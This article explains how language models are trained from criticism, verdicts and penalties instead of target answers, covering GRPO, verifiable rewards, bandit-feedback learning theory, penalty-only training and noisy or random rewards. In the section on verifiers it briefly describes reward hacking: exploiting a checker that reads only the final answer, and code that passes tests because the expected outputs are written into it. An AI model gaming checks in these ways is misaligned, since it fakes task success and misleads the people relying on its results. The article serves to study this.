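# Training Language Models on Criticism Without Giving Them the Right Answer

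## Feedback that says what is wrong and withholds the answer

After training a language model on a very large body of writing, developers train it further for the work they want it to do. The simplest method is to collect correct answers and train the model to reproduce them. Another is to let the model answer and then criticize its answer, for example by telling it that the answer is wrong, that the third line of the proof does not follow, or that two statements cannot both be true. The model may then learn without ever seeing a correct answer, and in some settings nobody has one to show it.

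Criticizing an answer often takes less effort than correcting it. Hanneke, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *PAC Learning with Bandit Feedback*, point out that a person can answer "Is this an image of a horse?" faster than they can pick the right label from a long list. But criticism gives the model less information, since "wrong" leaves open what would have been right. Results can also be hard to interpret, because correct answers get into such training indirectly, for instance through the list of solutions that an automatic marker uses. A model that seems to learn from criticism may really be learning from those answers.

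### One wrong sum and five replies

Suppose a model answers 17 × 24 in three lines: 17 × 20 = 340; 17 × 4 = 58; 340 + 58 = 398. The second line is wrong because 17 × 4 is 68, so the correct total is 408. A trainer could reply in at least five ways.

| Kind of feedback | The reply in this case | What the model still has to find |
|---|---|---|
| Target answer | "17 × 20 = 340; 17 × 4 = 68; 340 + 68 = 408" | Nothing |
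| Verdict | "Wrong" | The place of the error and the right total |
| Critique that locates the error | "The second line is wrong; the other two steps are sound" | The value of 17 × 4, and a new sum |
| Critique that gives the answer away | "17 × 4 is 68, so your total is 10 too low" | One addition |
| Question that exposes a contradiction | "What is 17 × 2? And twice that?" | That 68 conflicts with 58, and which of them to give up |

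A target answer is a correct response that the model learns to imitate. A verdict conveys only whether a response is right. A critique is feedback on what is wrong with a response, written by a person, a program or another model.

Critics can easily correct an error when they mean only to locate it. For example, "Your second line is 10 too low" reveals the correct value, because the reader can add 10 to that line and get 408. Even feedback that only identifies the wrong line provides some extra information, because it implies that the other two steps are correct.

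The question about 17 × 2 is an example of cross-examination, which uses follow-up questions to bring out contradictions between a model's statements. The questioner does not need to know what 17 × 4 is. If the model answers 34 and then 68, it has contradicted the 58 in its second line and must withdraw one of the two figures. But the contradiction does not show which figure is wrong, so the model could withdraw 68 and keep 58.

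### How a response becomes a change in the weights

None of these replies changes a model by itself. In *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of feedback in words, Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) distinguish critiques that a model reads while answering from critiques used in its training. Reading a critique while answering can redirect that one response, but it leaves the model's weights (its numerical parameters) unchanged. Training on critiques changes the weights and so affects every later response.

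A model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, one after another. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it:

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_{t}\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the weights. The policy is the model viewed as this distribution over responses, and a rollout is one response sampled from the policy during training. The prior is the model's distribution over responses before that training begins.

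Imitation, or supervised fine-tuning, takes a target answer and shifts the weights so that each of its tokens becomes more probable. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, write the loss to be minimised as

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\sum_t\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big]$$

The text comes from outside, and the model need never have produced anything like it. Reinforcement learning works instead on the model's own rollouts. It attaches a number to each, the reward $R(y)$, and its basic form, the policy gradient, changes the weights in the direction

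$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\cdot R(y)\Big]$$

For every token in the rollout, the procedure finds the change in the weights that would make the token more probable and multiplies that change by the reward. A reward of 1 gives the same update as imitation, but on the model's own text. A reward of 0 gives no update. A reward of −1 reverses the update and makes the rollout less probable. Since probabilities sum to one, other outputs must then become more probable. Penalty-only training lowers the probability of wrong rollouts and never directly raises the probability of right ones, so its results depend entirely on which outputs those are.

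Because the reward covers the whole response, a penalty on the solution that ended in 398 applies to the correct step, "17 × 20 = 340", as much as to the faulty one, "17 × 4 = 58". Training can distinguish the two steps only over many samples. The correct step also appears in rollouts that end in 408, so the rewards and penalties on it tend to cancel, while the penalties on the faulty step accumulate.

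Most recent work on reasoning uses a variant of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several attempts at the same prompt and scores each one against the group's average reward. Suppose one of four attempts at 17 × 24 is right and gets a reward of 1, while the others get 0. The average is 0.25, so the right attempt scores +0.75 and each wrong one scores −0.25 (the standard version also divides by the group's standard deviation). The upward weight on the right attempt equals the combined downward weight on the three wrong ones. An ordinary GRPO run therefore learns from both success and failure, and its results cannot be attributed to criticism alone. If all four attempts fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

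The rewards usually come from a program. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) describes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a task-specific verifier checks the final answer or runs the finished code. For mathematics, the verifier normally uses an answer key, a list of correct final answers that the model does not see. Such checkers make mistakes. One that checks only the last number would give full reward to "17 × 20 = 350; 17 × 4 = 58; total 408", where both products are wrong but the errors cancel. Researchers call it reward hacking when training raises the reward by exploiting such mistakes without making the model better at the task. *Why Code, Why Now* (2026) mentions a common case in programming, where a program passes its tests because the expected outputs are written into it.

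Experimenters often measure the effect of training with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled responses is correct. A model with an independent 10% chance of success on each attempt at every problem has a pass@1 of 10% and a pass@10 of about 65%. A model that always solves half of the problems and never solves the other half has 50% at every $k$. Training that turned the first model into the second would raise pass@1 fivefold but lower pass@10. A gain in pass@1 alone therefore cannot show whether a model has acquired a new ability or has become more consistent at what it could already sometimes do.

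### Three facts to establish about any experiment

The meaning of such a result depends on who found the flaw, whether anyone in the process had the right answer, and what text the model learned to produce or avoid.

Suppose a checker has 408 stored as the correct answer and marks a solution ending in 398 "wrong". The trainer then lowers the probability of that solution. The model never sees 408 and learns only what to avoid. This method works only on problems where someone already knows the answer, or where a program can test a proposed answer without having the correct one stored.

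A stronger model might write that the second line is wrong. The first model then revises its solution and arrives at 408, and the trainer uses the revision as a target. Although nobody gave the model an outside answer, the last step trains it to imitate a correct solution, and the criticism was used to obtain that solution. If the trainer also discards every revision that disagrees with an answer key, the key determines which revisions become targets. Tayal and colleagues describe a family of methods whose training data consist of a prompt, a critique of a first response and a revised output. Evaluating a claim that such a model "learned from critiques" requires checking where the revised outputs came from.

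A third trainer asks the model for 17 × 2 and doubles the result to get 68, which conflicts with the model's answer of 58 for 17 × 4. A judge (the model or person whose decision sets the reward) then rewards consistency. It may be that nobody knew the right answer here, but the model could earn full reward by claiming that 17 × 2 is 29, since twice 29 is 58.

A model that criticises its own work may repeat the misunderstanding that caused the error. Tayal and colleagues report that self-correction gets worse when the critic has the same blind spots as the model that wrote the answer.

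### How much a verdict conveys

In information theory, a message of probability $p$ carries $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, so less probable messages carry more information. If a question has two equally likely answers and the model picks one, "wrong" has a probability of one half, so it carries one bit and identifies the right answer. If there are a thousand equally likely answers, "wrong" has a probability of 999 in 1,000, so it carries about 0.0014 bits and rules out one answer. "Right" would carry almost 10 bits, but its probability is only 1 in 1,000, so the average verdict carries about 0.011 bits.

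Morris and colleagues generalize this point. Sampled responses carry no useful signal for the task without their rewards, so $k$ samples of one prompt provide $k\cdot H(R)$ bits of useful information, where $H(R)$, the entropy of the reward, is the average information in a verdict. If the reward is either right or wrong, this is at most $k$ bits, and exactly $k$ only when the model succeeds half the time. *Why Code, Why Now* draws a pessimistic conclusion from such figures, arguing that a pass or fail doesn't show where or why a program failed, whereas a model trained on existing programs gets the correct token at every step.

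A trained model, however, does not assign all answers equal probability. Suppose its prior puts 60% on 398, 35% on 408, and the remaining 5% on everything else. Learning that 398 is wrong now provides 1.3 bits of information, and if its 60% is redistributed to the other answers in proportion, 408 rises to 87.5%. One policy gradient step only shifts the probabilities slightly and does not reproduce this update exactly. A verdict is therefore more useful when the prior leaves few serious candidates.

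In their main experiment, Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, on GSM8K, a set of 7,500 school-level word problems. GRPO raised the model's accuracy from 76% to 91% by adjusting only 13 parameters, and to 95% with 120. Training it to imitate written solutions reached 83% and 84% with the same numbers of parameters. They suggest that GRPO's right-or-wrong verdicts carry few bits of information, but relevant ones, while a written solution also carries many bits of wording and style that the model cannot separate from the mathematics.

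The experiment measures how small a change in the weights is enough, not how many verdicts it takes to find that change. Training used 90,000 verdicts, from four samples per problem over three passes through the data. Thirteen numbers can hardly contain school arithmetic, so the ability must have been in the model already. The team raises the possibility that the Qwen models' original training data included similar problems.

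### The price of hearing only "right" or "wrong"

Learning theory has a precise version of the comparison between verdicts and labels. In each round, a learner receives an example and assigns it one of $k$ labels. It is then told the correct label in the full-information model, but only whether its guess was right in the bandit model. The term "bandit" comes from slot machines, where a player finds out only what the chosen arm pays. *The Real Price of Bandit Information in Multiclass Classification* (Erez, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a human rater who sees a picture and one proposed label, out of more than 10,000, and answers only yes or no.

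The classical results count mistakes in the worst case. These results apply when the learner knows a class of candidate rules, one rule in the class is right about every example (the "realizable" case), an adversary chooses the examples, and computation is unlimited. A simple case shows why the number of labels matters. Suppose there are several distinct examples, and each can have any of $k$ labels independently of the others. A learner that is told the right label after each guess makes at most one mistake per example, while a learner that is told only whether its guess was right has to try the labels one by one and makes $(k-1)/2$ mistakes per example on average if the right label is chosen uniformly at random.

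Daniely and Halbertal (2013), in *The price of bandit information in multiclass online classification*, proved that for every class of rules, a learner told only whether each guess is right needs to make at most $8k\ln k$ times as many mistakes as a learner told the correct label. Their algorithm keeps a collection of sets of rules that are still possible and assigns the collection a size. The size starts at $k^{2L}$, where $L$ (the Littlestone dimension) is the number of mistakes that the best deterministic learner with full labels cannot avoid. The algorithm always guesses the label that would shrink the collection most if it turned out to be wrong. Each mistake then removes at least a fraction $1/(2k)$ of the size, which can never fall below 1 because the true rule stays in, so the learner makes fewer than $4Lk\ln k$ mistakes. The ratio in the theorem has a further factor of 2 because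 a learner with full labels that guesses at random may make only $L/2$ mistakes.

Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues (2024), in *Bandit-Feedback Online Multiclass Classification*, trace a bound on this ratio for every class back to Auer and Long (1999), in *Structural Results About On-Line Learning Models with and Without Queries*. That bound is of order $k\log k$ for deterministic learners, the same order as the one Daniely and Halbertal believed was the first. Long's *New bounds on the price of bandit feedback* (2017) showed that a factor of $(1+o(1))\,k\ln k$ is the best possible up to the leading constant. Long later published a sharper lower bound, but its proof relied on a false lemma, which Geneson's *A note on the price of bandit feedback for mistake-bounded online learning* (2021) repaired. Filmus and colleagues proved that the factor falls to order $k$ if the learner may randomise its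 guesses, and that some classes require a factor that large. With a thousand labels, a learner told only whether its guesses are right may thus have to make several hundred times as many mistakes as one shown the right answers. With two labels it makes no extra mistakes, because learning that a guess is wrong reveals the answer.

Withholding the answer causes fewer extra mistakes under different assumptions. If no rule in the class is perfect and one counts only mistakes in excess of the best rule's, Daniely and Halbertal's factor drops to about $\sqrt{k}$, up to logarithms. Erez and colleagues improved on this for finite classes with a single correct label per example, showing that the unavoidable excess over $T$ rounds is of the order of the smaller of $|H|+\sqrt{T}$ and $\sqrt{kT\log|H|}$, where $|H|$ is the number of candidate rules. When $|H|$ is small, the learner makes a fixed number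 of extra mistakes, about $|H|$, but otherwise matches a learner that is shown the correct labels, up to logarithmic factors. For 10,000 labels and a million rounds, "small" means fewer than roughly 100,000 rules.

When examples are drawn at random instead of chosen by an adversary, a learner that guesses uniformly among $k$ labels is right once in $k$ tries on average, so it needs about $k$ verdicts to get one labelled example. Hanneke and colleagues improved on this by narrowing the candidates in stages. Their learner first guesses among all $k$ labels until it can predict a list of about $k/2$ that contains the right one, then guesses only within that list, and so on down to a single label. The number of examples it needs grows, up to logarithmic factors, with the total number of alternatives that remain possible across the examples, and they proved that no learner can do substantially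 better.

These theorems bear on language models because training with a right-or-wrong reward has the same form. *RAPID* (2025), which presents a reinforcement learning algorithm for small language models, treats the prompt as the example, the complete response as the action and correctness as the reward. Language models can learn this way even though $k$ would be astronomically large if every possible response counted as a label. The theorems would make learning hopeless at that size, but they assume that each example has one correct label, or at most a few, whereas a great many different texts end correctly in 408. They also describe the worst class of rules, while a pretrained model already gives most absurd responses a probability close to zero, so it is more like the learner with few candidate rules. Learning still depends on the number of plausible alternatives, so a verdict helps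 a model whose probability is split between 398 and 408 but does very little for one whose probability is spread over a huge number of answers.

### What a better question or a located error adds

In *PAC Learning with Query Feedback*, Hutton, Melrod and Shao (2026) let the learner ask whether the right label belongs to a set of labels, chosen from a fixed menu of permitted sets. If the menu allows any set, ten yes-or-no questions that each halve the candidates can identify one label among a thousand, while guessing one label at a time may take 999 questions. A question about a set that contains all remaining candidates reveals nothing. Every reply is one bit long, so the saving comes from the choice of question. This is some reason to expect more from well-chosen questions than from repeatedly marking single answers right or wrong.

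In theory, critiques help even more. In *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025) consider a solution of $L$ steps, with $|S|$ possible entries for each step and one correct sequence. They measure difficulty by the length of the longest series of attempts in which each attempt can still reveal something new about the reward. This length grows as $|S|^L$ when the learner hears only whether the whole solution is right. It grows as $|S|\cdot L$ when the learner hears which step is the first wrong one, because the learner can keep the earlier steps and try alternatives for that step alone. Correcting the first mistake reduces the growth to $L$, and giving the full solution reduces it to a constant. For three steps with ten options each, the figures are 1,000, 30, 3 and 1, ignoring constant factors. Identifying the first wrong step gives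 by far the largest reduction, and it doesn't require supplying any correct steps.

The result concerns a model that takes in feedback while its weights stay fixed, so it does not directly predict what training on critiques will achieve. It also assumes that the true hypothesis is among those considered, that the learner can tell which hypotheses a critique rules out, and that the critiques are unbiased, meaning that on average no false hypothesis fits them better than the true one. The last condition is hard to meet when the critic is itself a language model. If the critic objects to "17 × 20 = 340", the learner will try to replace a correct line.

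## Penalising wrong answers and rewarding nothing

The simplest criticism a trainer can give is the verdict "wrong", but an ordinary GRPO run mixes it with rewards for right answers. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained one copy of a model only by rewarding its correct rollouts and another only by penalising its wrong ones, and compared both with copies trained on all rollouts. The penalty-only copy did about as well on mathematics problems as the others and kept more variety in its answers.

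### One objective in two halves

Zhu and colleagues start from RLVR with a reward of +1 for a right response and −1 for a wrong one. Maximising the expected reward means raising the total probability of right responses and lowering that of wrong ones, which gives two losses to minimise:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PSR}}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\sum_{y:\,r(x,y)=1}\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\Big],\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{NSR}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\sum_{y:\,r(x,y)=-1}\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\Big]$$

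Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$. PSR stands for positive sample reinforcement, and NSR for negative sample reinforcement, the usual name for penalty-only training.

Every response is either right or wrong, so the total probabilities of right and wrong responses add up to one, and the two losses differ only by a constant: $\mathcal{L}_{\text{NSR}}=1+\mathcal{L}_{\text{PSR}}$. Any change in the weights therefore changes both losses by the same amount. With unlimited rollouts and very small steps, both methods would produce the same model, so a difference in results has to come from the limited number of rollouts and the details of the updates. If a model fails all eight attempts at a problem, positive-only training has nothing to reinforce, while penalty-only training applies eight penalties. If all eight attempts succeed, only positive-only training updates the model.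 It therefore keeps reinforcing solutions to problems the model can already solve, while penalty-only training updates only on the model's mistakes.

The team trained two Qwen models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B, on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, a collection of competition problems for school students. Each batch contained 1,024 problems with 8 rollouts per problem. The models never trained on a correct solution, but the team still used an answer key to mark every rollout right or wrong, as in ordinary RLVR. The experiment can therefore show whether a model needs correct text to imitate, but not whether it can learn from penalties on problems that nobody has solved.

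The comparison is also a little less clean than it appears from the two formulas. Every run included a small bonus for varied output, so the penalty was not the only influence on the penalty-only run. The GRPO runs, and those with PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization, an older method that uses a second model to estimate the expected reward), also had a term that kept the model close to its starting point. The team left this term out of the positive-only and penalty-only runs because results were better without it.

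### What the penalties achieved

The table shows Qwen2.5-Math-7B's pass@1 and pass@256, in percent, after each kind of training. AIME 2025 and AMC23 are sets of American competition problems.

| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 | AMC23, pass@1 | AMC23, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
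| Penalty-only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 |
| Positive-only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 97.5 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 | 62.0 | 97.5 |
| Penalties plus a tenth of the reward | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 | 62.0 | 97.5 |

On MATH, training with penalties alone raised pass@1 by 12.5 points, within a point of GRPO and PPO. It did not improve pass@256, which was already 96.9% for the base model, so the model became more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. Positive-only training raised pass@1 by a similar amount but fell behind the untrained model from four attempts on (81.6% against 83.7% at four) and trailed it by nearly six points at 256. It had made some correct solutions so improbable that 256 samples did not include them.

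The AIME set has only 30 problems, so its results are weaker evidence than the MATH results. The rise from 46.7% to 53.3% at 256 attempts means the model solved 16 problems instead of 14. At one attempt, positive-only training did best on AIME.

Measurements during training are consistent with this explanation. The entropy of the model's output, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability, stayed close to the base model's under penalty-only training and dropped quickly under positive-only training. The share of training problems on which all eight rollouts were right rose fastest in the positive-only run. Positive-only training keeps rewarding answers to these problems even though there are no wrong answers left to penalise.

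Qwen3-4B has a "thinking" mode, in which it writes out long reasoning before it answers, and a mode without it. Zhu and colleagues trained and tested it with thinking switched off. Penalty-only training brought it to 94.0% on MATH with one attempt and 98.0% with 64 attempts. The original model scored 94.5% and 97.8% with thinking switched on, so penalties had recovered almost all of an ability the model already had. GRPO did the same (93.9% and 98.2%). Positive-only training did not improve the model, and it lowered pass@k considerably on MATH and AMC23. The team's explanation is that rewards strengthen whichever behaviour is most common in the correct rollouts, even when the model is capable of a better one.

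The last row of the table comes from a mixed method, which the team named Weighted-REINFORCE after the basic policy gradient algorithm. It keeps the full penalty and multiplies the reward for right rollouts by $\lambda=0.1$:

$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{PSR}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{NSR}}$$

The two losses differ only by a constant, so $\lambda$ changes how much each sampled rollout counts but not which policy would minimise the total. On MATH, this mixture had the best or equal-best score at every number of attempts up to 64, and it avoided the decline that pure penalties caused after hundreds of updates. But it trains directly on correct solutions, so its results are not evidence about criticism alone.

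### Where the lost probability goes

Zhu and colleagues worked out the effect of a single update on a single token to find out which responses gain the probability that a penalty takes away.

Before a model chooses its next token, it computes a number $z_v$, called a logit, for every token $v$ in its vocabulary. The probabilities follow from the logits by

$$\pi_v=\frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_{u}e^{z_u}}$$

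Suppose the model has sampled token $y$ in a response that turned out wrong. The penalty makes $\pi_y$ itself the quantity to minimise. Differentiating it gives $\partial\pi_y/\partial z_y=\pi_y(1-\pi_y)$ for the sampled token and $\partial\pi_y/\partial z_v=-\pi_y\pi_v$ for any other. A step of size $\eta$ against this gradient changes the logits by

$$\Delta z_y=-\eta\,\pi_y(1-\pi_y),\qquad \Delta z_v=+\eta\,\pi_y\,\pi_v\quad(v\neq y)$$

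Every token the model did not sample gets a boost in proportion to its current probability, and these formulas do not use the right answer.

Suppose that at some point in a solution the model gives "6" a probability of 0.5, "7" 0.3 and "2" 0.2. "7" is right, "6" is wrong, and "2" might start another valid solution. The model samples "6" and the trainer penalises it with a step size of 1, which changes the logits by −0.25 for "6", +0.15 for "7" and +0.10 for "2". Multiplying each probability by the exponential of its logit change gives 0.389, 0.349 and 0.221, and dividing these by their sum, 0.959, gives the new probabilities in the third column below. The last column shows what happens if the model samples "7" instead and the trainer rewards it, which raises the logit for "7" and lowers the other two.

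| Next token | Before | After a penalty on "6" | After a reward for "7" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "6" (wrong) | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| "7" (right) | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| "2" (possibly right) | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.19 |

Rewarding the right token and penalising the wrong one raise the right token's probability by about the same amount. But the reward lowers the probability of "2", while the penalty raises it. Over thousands of updates, rewards can therefore eliminate solutions that did not appear in the samples.

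The second example has a worse prior. The sampled wrong token again has a probability of 0.5, but another wrong token has 0.49 and the right one has only 0.01. The same step changes the logits by −0.25, +0.245 and +0.005. The other wrong token rises from 0.49 to 0.61, and the right one falls from 0.01 to about 0.0098. The right token's logit increases, but the other wrong token's increases 49 times as much. The right token falls only because the step is large, and with a step size below about a third it would rise slightly. If the sampled wrong token had been the less likely of the two wrong tokens, say with a probability of 0.2 against 0.79, the right token would have fallen however small the step.

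A single bad update may do no lasting harm, because the next rollout will probably contain the other wrong token and be penalised too. The long-run effect depends on the average update. The loss that the team used in practice divides $\pi_y$ by its value at the time of sampling, which cancels the factor $\pi_y$ in the formulas above at the first update. Each wrong sample then pushes the right token's logit up by $p$, the right token's own probability, and wrong samples occur with probability $1-p$. The average push is therefore $p(1-p)$, which is 0.21 in the first example and 0.0099 in the second. Rewarding right samples gives the same average push, but in fewer, larger steps. In the second example, a hundred samples give on average one push of 0.99 with rewards, compared with 99 pushes of 0.01 with penalties. With either method, a right answer that has almost no probability gains almost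 nothing on average.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that penalties refine knowledge the model already has and do not introduce new behaviour. This limits what penalties can do where they are most needed, on problems where every rollout fails and GRPO has no signal. For these problems, *Know What You Know* (2026) gives each rollout in the group a fixed penalty, scaled by a measure of the model's uncertainty. But when every attempt fails, the right answer may have very little probability, and then most of the probability removed from the penalised answers will go to other mistakes.

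Results on weaker models broadly agree with this. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) repeated the comparison on tasks that its models were good at and tasks that they were bad at. Rewards alone and penalties alone both worked on the first group, but on the second, rewards alone did better and penalties brought minimal gains. Accounts conflict for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Zhu and colleagues added in the version they presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. In that version's abstract, they name all three models and claim a consistent improvement over the base model at every number of attempts. But according to a Paper Notes summary of *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, every method made Llama worse and penalties did the least damage. The summary is a secondary source and gives no figures for Llama, so it cannot settle the matter, though its account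 matches what the second worked example would lead us to expect.

### Sparing the steps that were right

Penalty-only training has no rewards to offset the penalties on correct steps in wrong solutions. It penalises a correct line like "17 × 20 = 340" whenever a later mistake makes the final answer wrong, and the model keeps writing that line only because the alternatives lead to wrong answers even more often.

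The gradient offers some protection, because its factor $1-\pi_y$ makes the push very small for tokens of which the model is almost certain, such as ordinary grammar. At a probability of 0.99, the logit moves by only 0.0099. At 0.7 it moves by 0.21, close to the maximum of 0.25, so a correct step about which the model has moderate doubts gets almost no protection. *ResRL*, an ICML 2026 paper, objects that penalty-only training may suppress what right and wrong responses have in common. It separates the shared part from the rest before applying the penalty.

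An earlier approach tried to find the step that had ruined the solution. Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, had GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro write new mathematics problems with solutions, fine-tuned smaller models on them, and then collected those models' own wrong attempts. They trained on these attempts with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that takes a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected one $y^-$ for the same prompt and minimises

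$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this training, $\beta$ sets the strength of the effect, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the preferred response gains probability relative to the rejected one.

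Adding more problems hardly improved results when the rejected examples were complete wrong solutions. Results did improve when the team cut each wrong solution off at its "first pit", the first step from which the model's own continuations can be expected to end in a wrong answer. In the solution that gives 17 × 24 as 398, continuations from the first line would often reach 408, but continuations from "17 × 4 = 58" would mostly end in 398, so the second line is the first pit. Training on these truncated solutions worked about as well as training on eight times as many problems with correct solutions only.

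The method finds the error by sampling and checking final answers, so it needs the correct answers but no critic. A pit can be a true step that leads the model into a dead end, as well as a false statement. More importantly for the question of criticism, the preferred side of every pair was a complete correct solution, so the eightfold gain shows that wrong attempts add a good deal to right ones, but not how much they would help on their own.

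### Near misses and random errors

Zhu and colleagues penalised only responses that the model had just produced, so the mistakes were ones it was inclined to make. Trainers can also use wrong answers from other sources, but the choice matters because a penalty can free only as much probability as the model gave the wrong answer. If a model tends to answer 398 when asked for 17 × 24, penalising an answer it would almost never give, such as 5, would leave 398 about as likely as before.

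Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, tested this with an unusual design in which nothing is penalised during training. They made two copies of Mistral-7B, an open model, and fine-tuned one to give right answers to school science questions and the other to give wrong ones. To choose among the options in a multiple-choice test, they scored each option $a$ for question $q$ by

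$$\log p^{+}(a\mid q)-\log p^{-}(a\mid q)$$

where $p^+$ and $p^-$ are the probabilities under the first and second copy. An option that looks like a typical mistake to the second copy loses points.

On the ARC-Challenge test, the base model got 60% right. Fine-tuning on all 6,615 available right answers raised this to 66%, and adding the second copy raised it to 81%. Most of that jump came early. Going from 64 to 128 wrong answers took only eight more updates and added nearly 15 points, while doubling the number of right answers added less than one point. Using the base model, without fine-tuning, in place of the first copy worked about as well, so the right answers were almost unnecessary.

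Hamdan and Yuret then varied the wrong answers. For the question "Which substance is a compound?", where the right answer is table salt, they used "salt water" from the same question, "reduce the energy requirements" from a different science question, or "is playing the piano" from an unrelated test. More plausible wrong answers helped more, but even unrelated phrases brought the score to 70%, better than training on right answers alone. So part of the effect does not depend on the content of the mistakes. Perhaps the second copy learned which phrases are probable in an answer whatever the question, and subtracting its score removed that bias.

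A few hundred wrong answers can hardly teach a model the facts it needs for other questions, so Hamdan and Yuret infer, as Zhu and colleagues do, that the model already had the knowledge. Their design works only when there is a list of options to score and someone knows which are wrong. On their other test, HellaSwag, the score rose from 83% to 96%. This result is harder to interpret because a language model wrote the wrong options, so the second copy may have learned partly to recognise machine-written text.

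Di, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, extended the idea to full mathematical solutions by training a model to be convincingly wrong. They rewarded the model most for well-formed solutions whose final answer disagreed with the answer key, and more still if two other models rated the reasoning highly. They then used these solutions as the rejected responses in DPO, and the trained model's own correct solutions as the preferred ones.

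The gains from training on plausible mistakes were small. Di and colleagues claim an average improvement of 2.03% over models already trained with GRPO, but their published scores on seven tests show a smaller one. They calculated their averages by dividing the sum of the seven scores by eight. Dividing by seven gives means that rise from 45.1 to 45.6 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, from 36.7 to 37.4 for the 3B version, and from 28.0 to 28.3 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Three of the seven scores fell for the 7B Qwen model. Plausible mistakes were still clearly better training material than ordinary wrong solutions. When those were used as the rejected answers, all three models ended up worse than before, with means of 44.4, 32.3 and 27.4.

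The full method uses the answer key to ensure that rejected solutions are wrong, and it raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average on the five mathematics tests from 33.3 to 34.5. Without that requirement, correct solutions could be rejected too, and the model averaged 27.0, lower than before this training.

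## Random rewards, other models and longer training as tests of the penalty-only result

Zhu and colleagues' penalty-only models improved when trained with true verdicts, but this does not prove that the models learned from the verdicts. A trainer can check by replacing the verdicts with random ones. If the scores still rise, something other than correct feedback is raising them.

The formulas for penalty-only training predict that coin tosses should achieve nothing. Suppose the right answer has probability $p$, the checker passes a wrong response with probability $\rho^+$, and it fails a right one with probability $\rho^-$. A penalised wrong sample pushes the right answer's logit up by $p$, and a penalised right sample pushes it down by $1-p$. The average push is

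$$(1-p)(1-\rho^+)\,p-p\,\rho^-(1-p)=p(1-p)\,(1-\rho^+-\rho^-)$$

A perfect checker gives the $p(1-p)$ from the previous section. A checker that tosses a coin has $\rho^+=\rho^-=\tfrac12$, so the last factor is zero. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty checkers, gives the same factor for ordinary GRPO.

The factor also explains why training can work despite many wrong verdicts. In one experiment in the survey, flipping the rewards on 40% of the questions reduced the factor to 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of 500 MATH problems, compared with 75.9% without flips. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30% flips, where the formula predicts only slower learning. Penalty-only training is especially vulnerable to checkers that reject correct responses, because it learns only from rejected responses. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit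 of 226,000 rejected responses in which 38.5% were correct, most of them rejected because of language, formatting or notation.

### Rewards decided by coin toss

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) ran the coin-toss experiment on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one of the models that Zhu and colleagues used. They trained it with GRPO under five different rewards and kept everything else the same. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

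| Which responses earn a reward of 1 | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| Those with the right answer | 29.1 |
| Those that match the model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| Those that match a most common answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| A random half | 21.4 |
| Any that put an answer in a box | 13.8 |

Random rewards produced nearly three quarters of the gain from true rewards. Other probabilities of reward, from 0.1% to 70%, also worked, though at different speeds. A probability of zero changed nothing, as expected.

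The effect was much weaker on new problems and on other models. True rewards had a clear advantage on AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models' training data, while the other rewards changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points. Llama models and OLMo2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, mostly stayed about the same or got worse under random and incorrect rewards.

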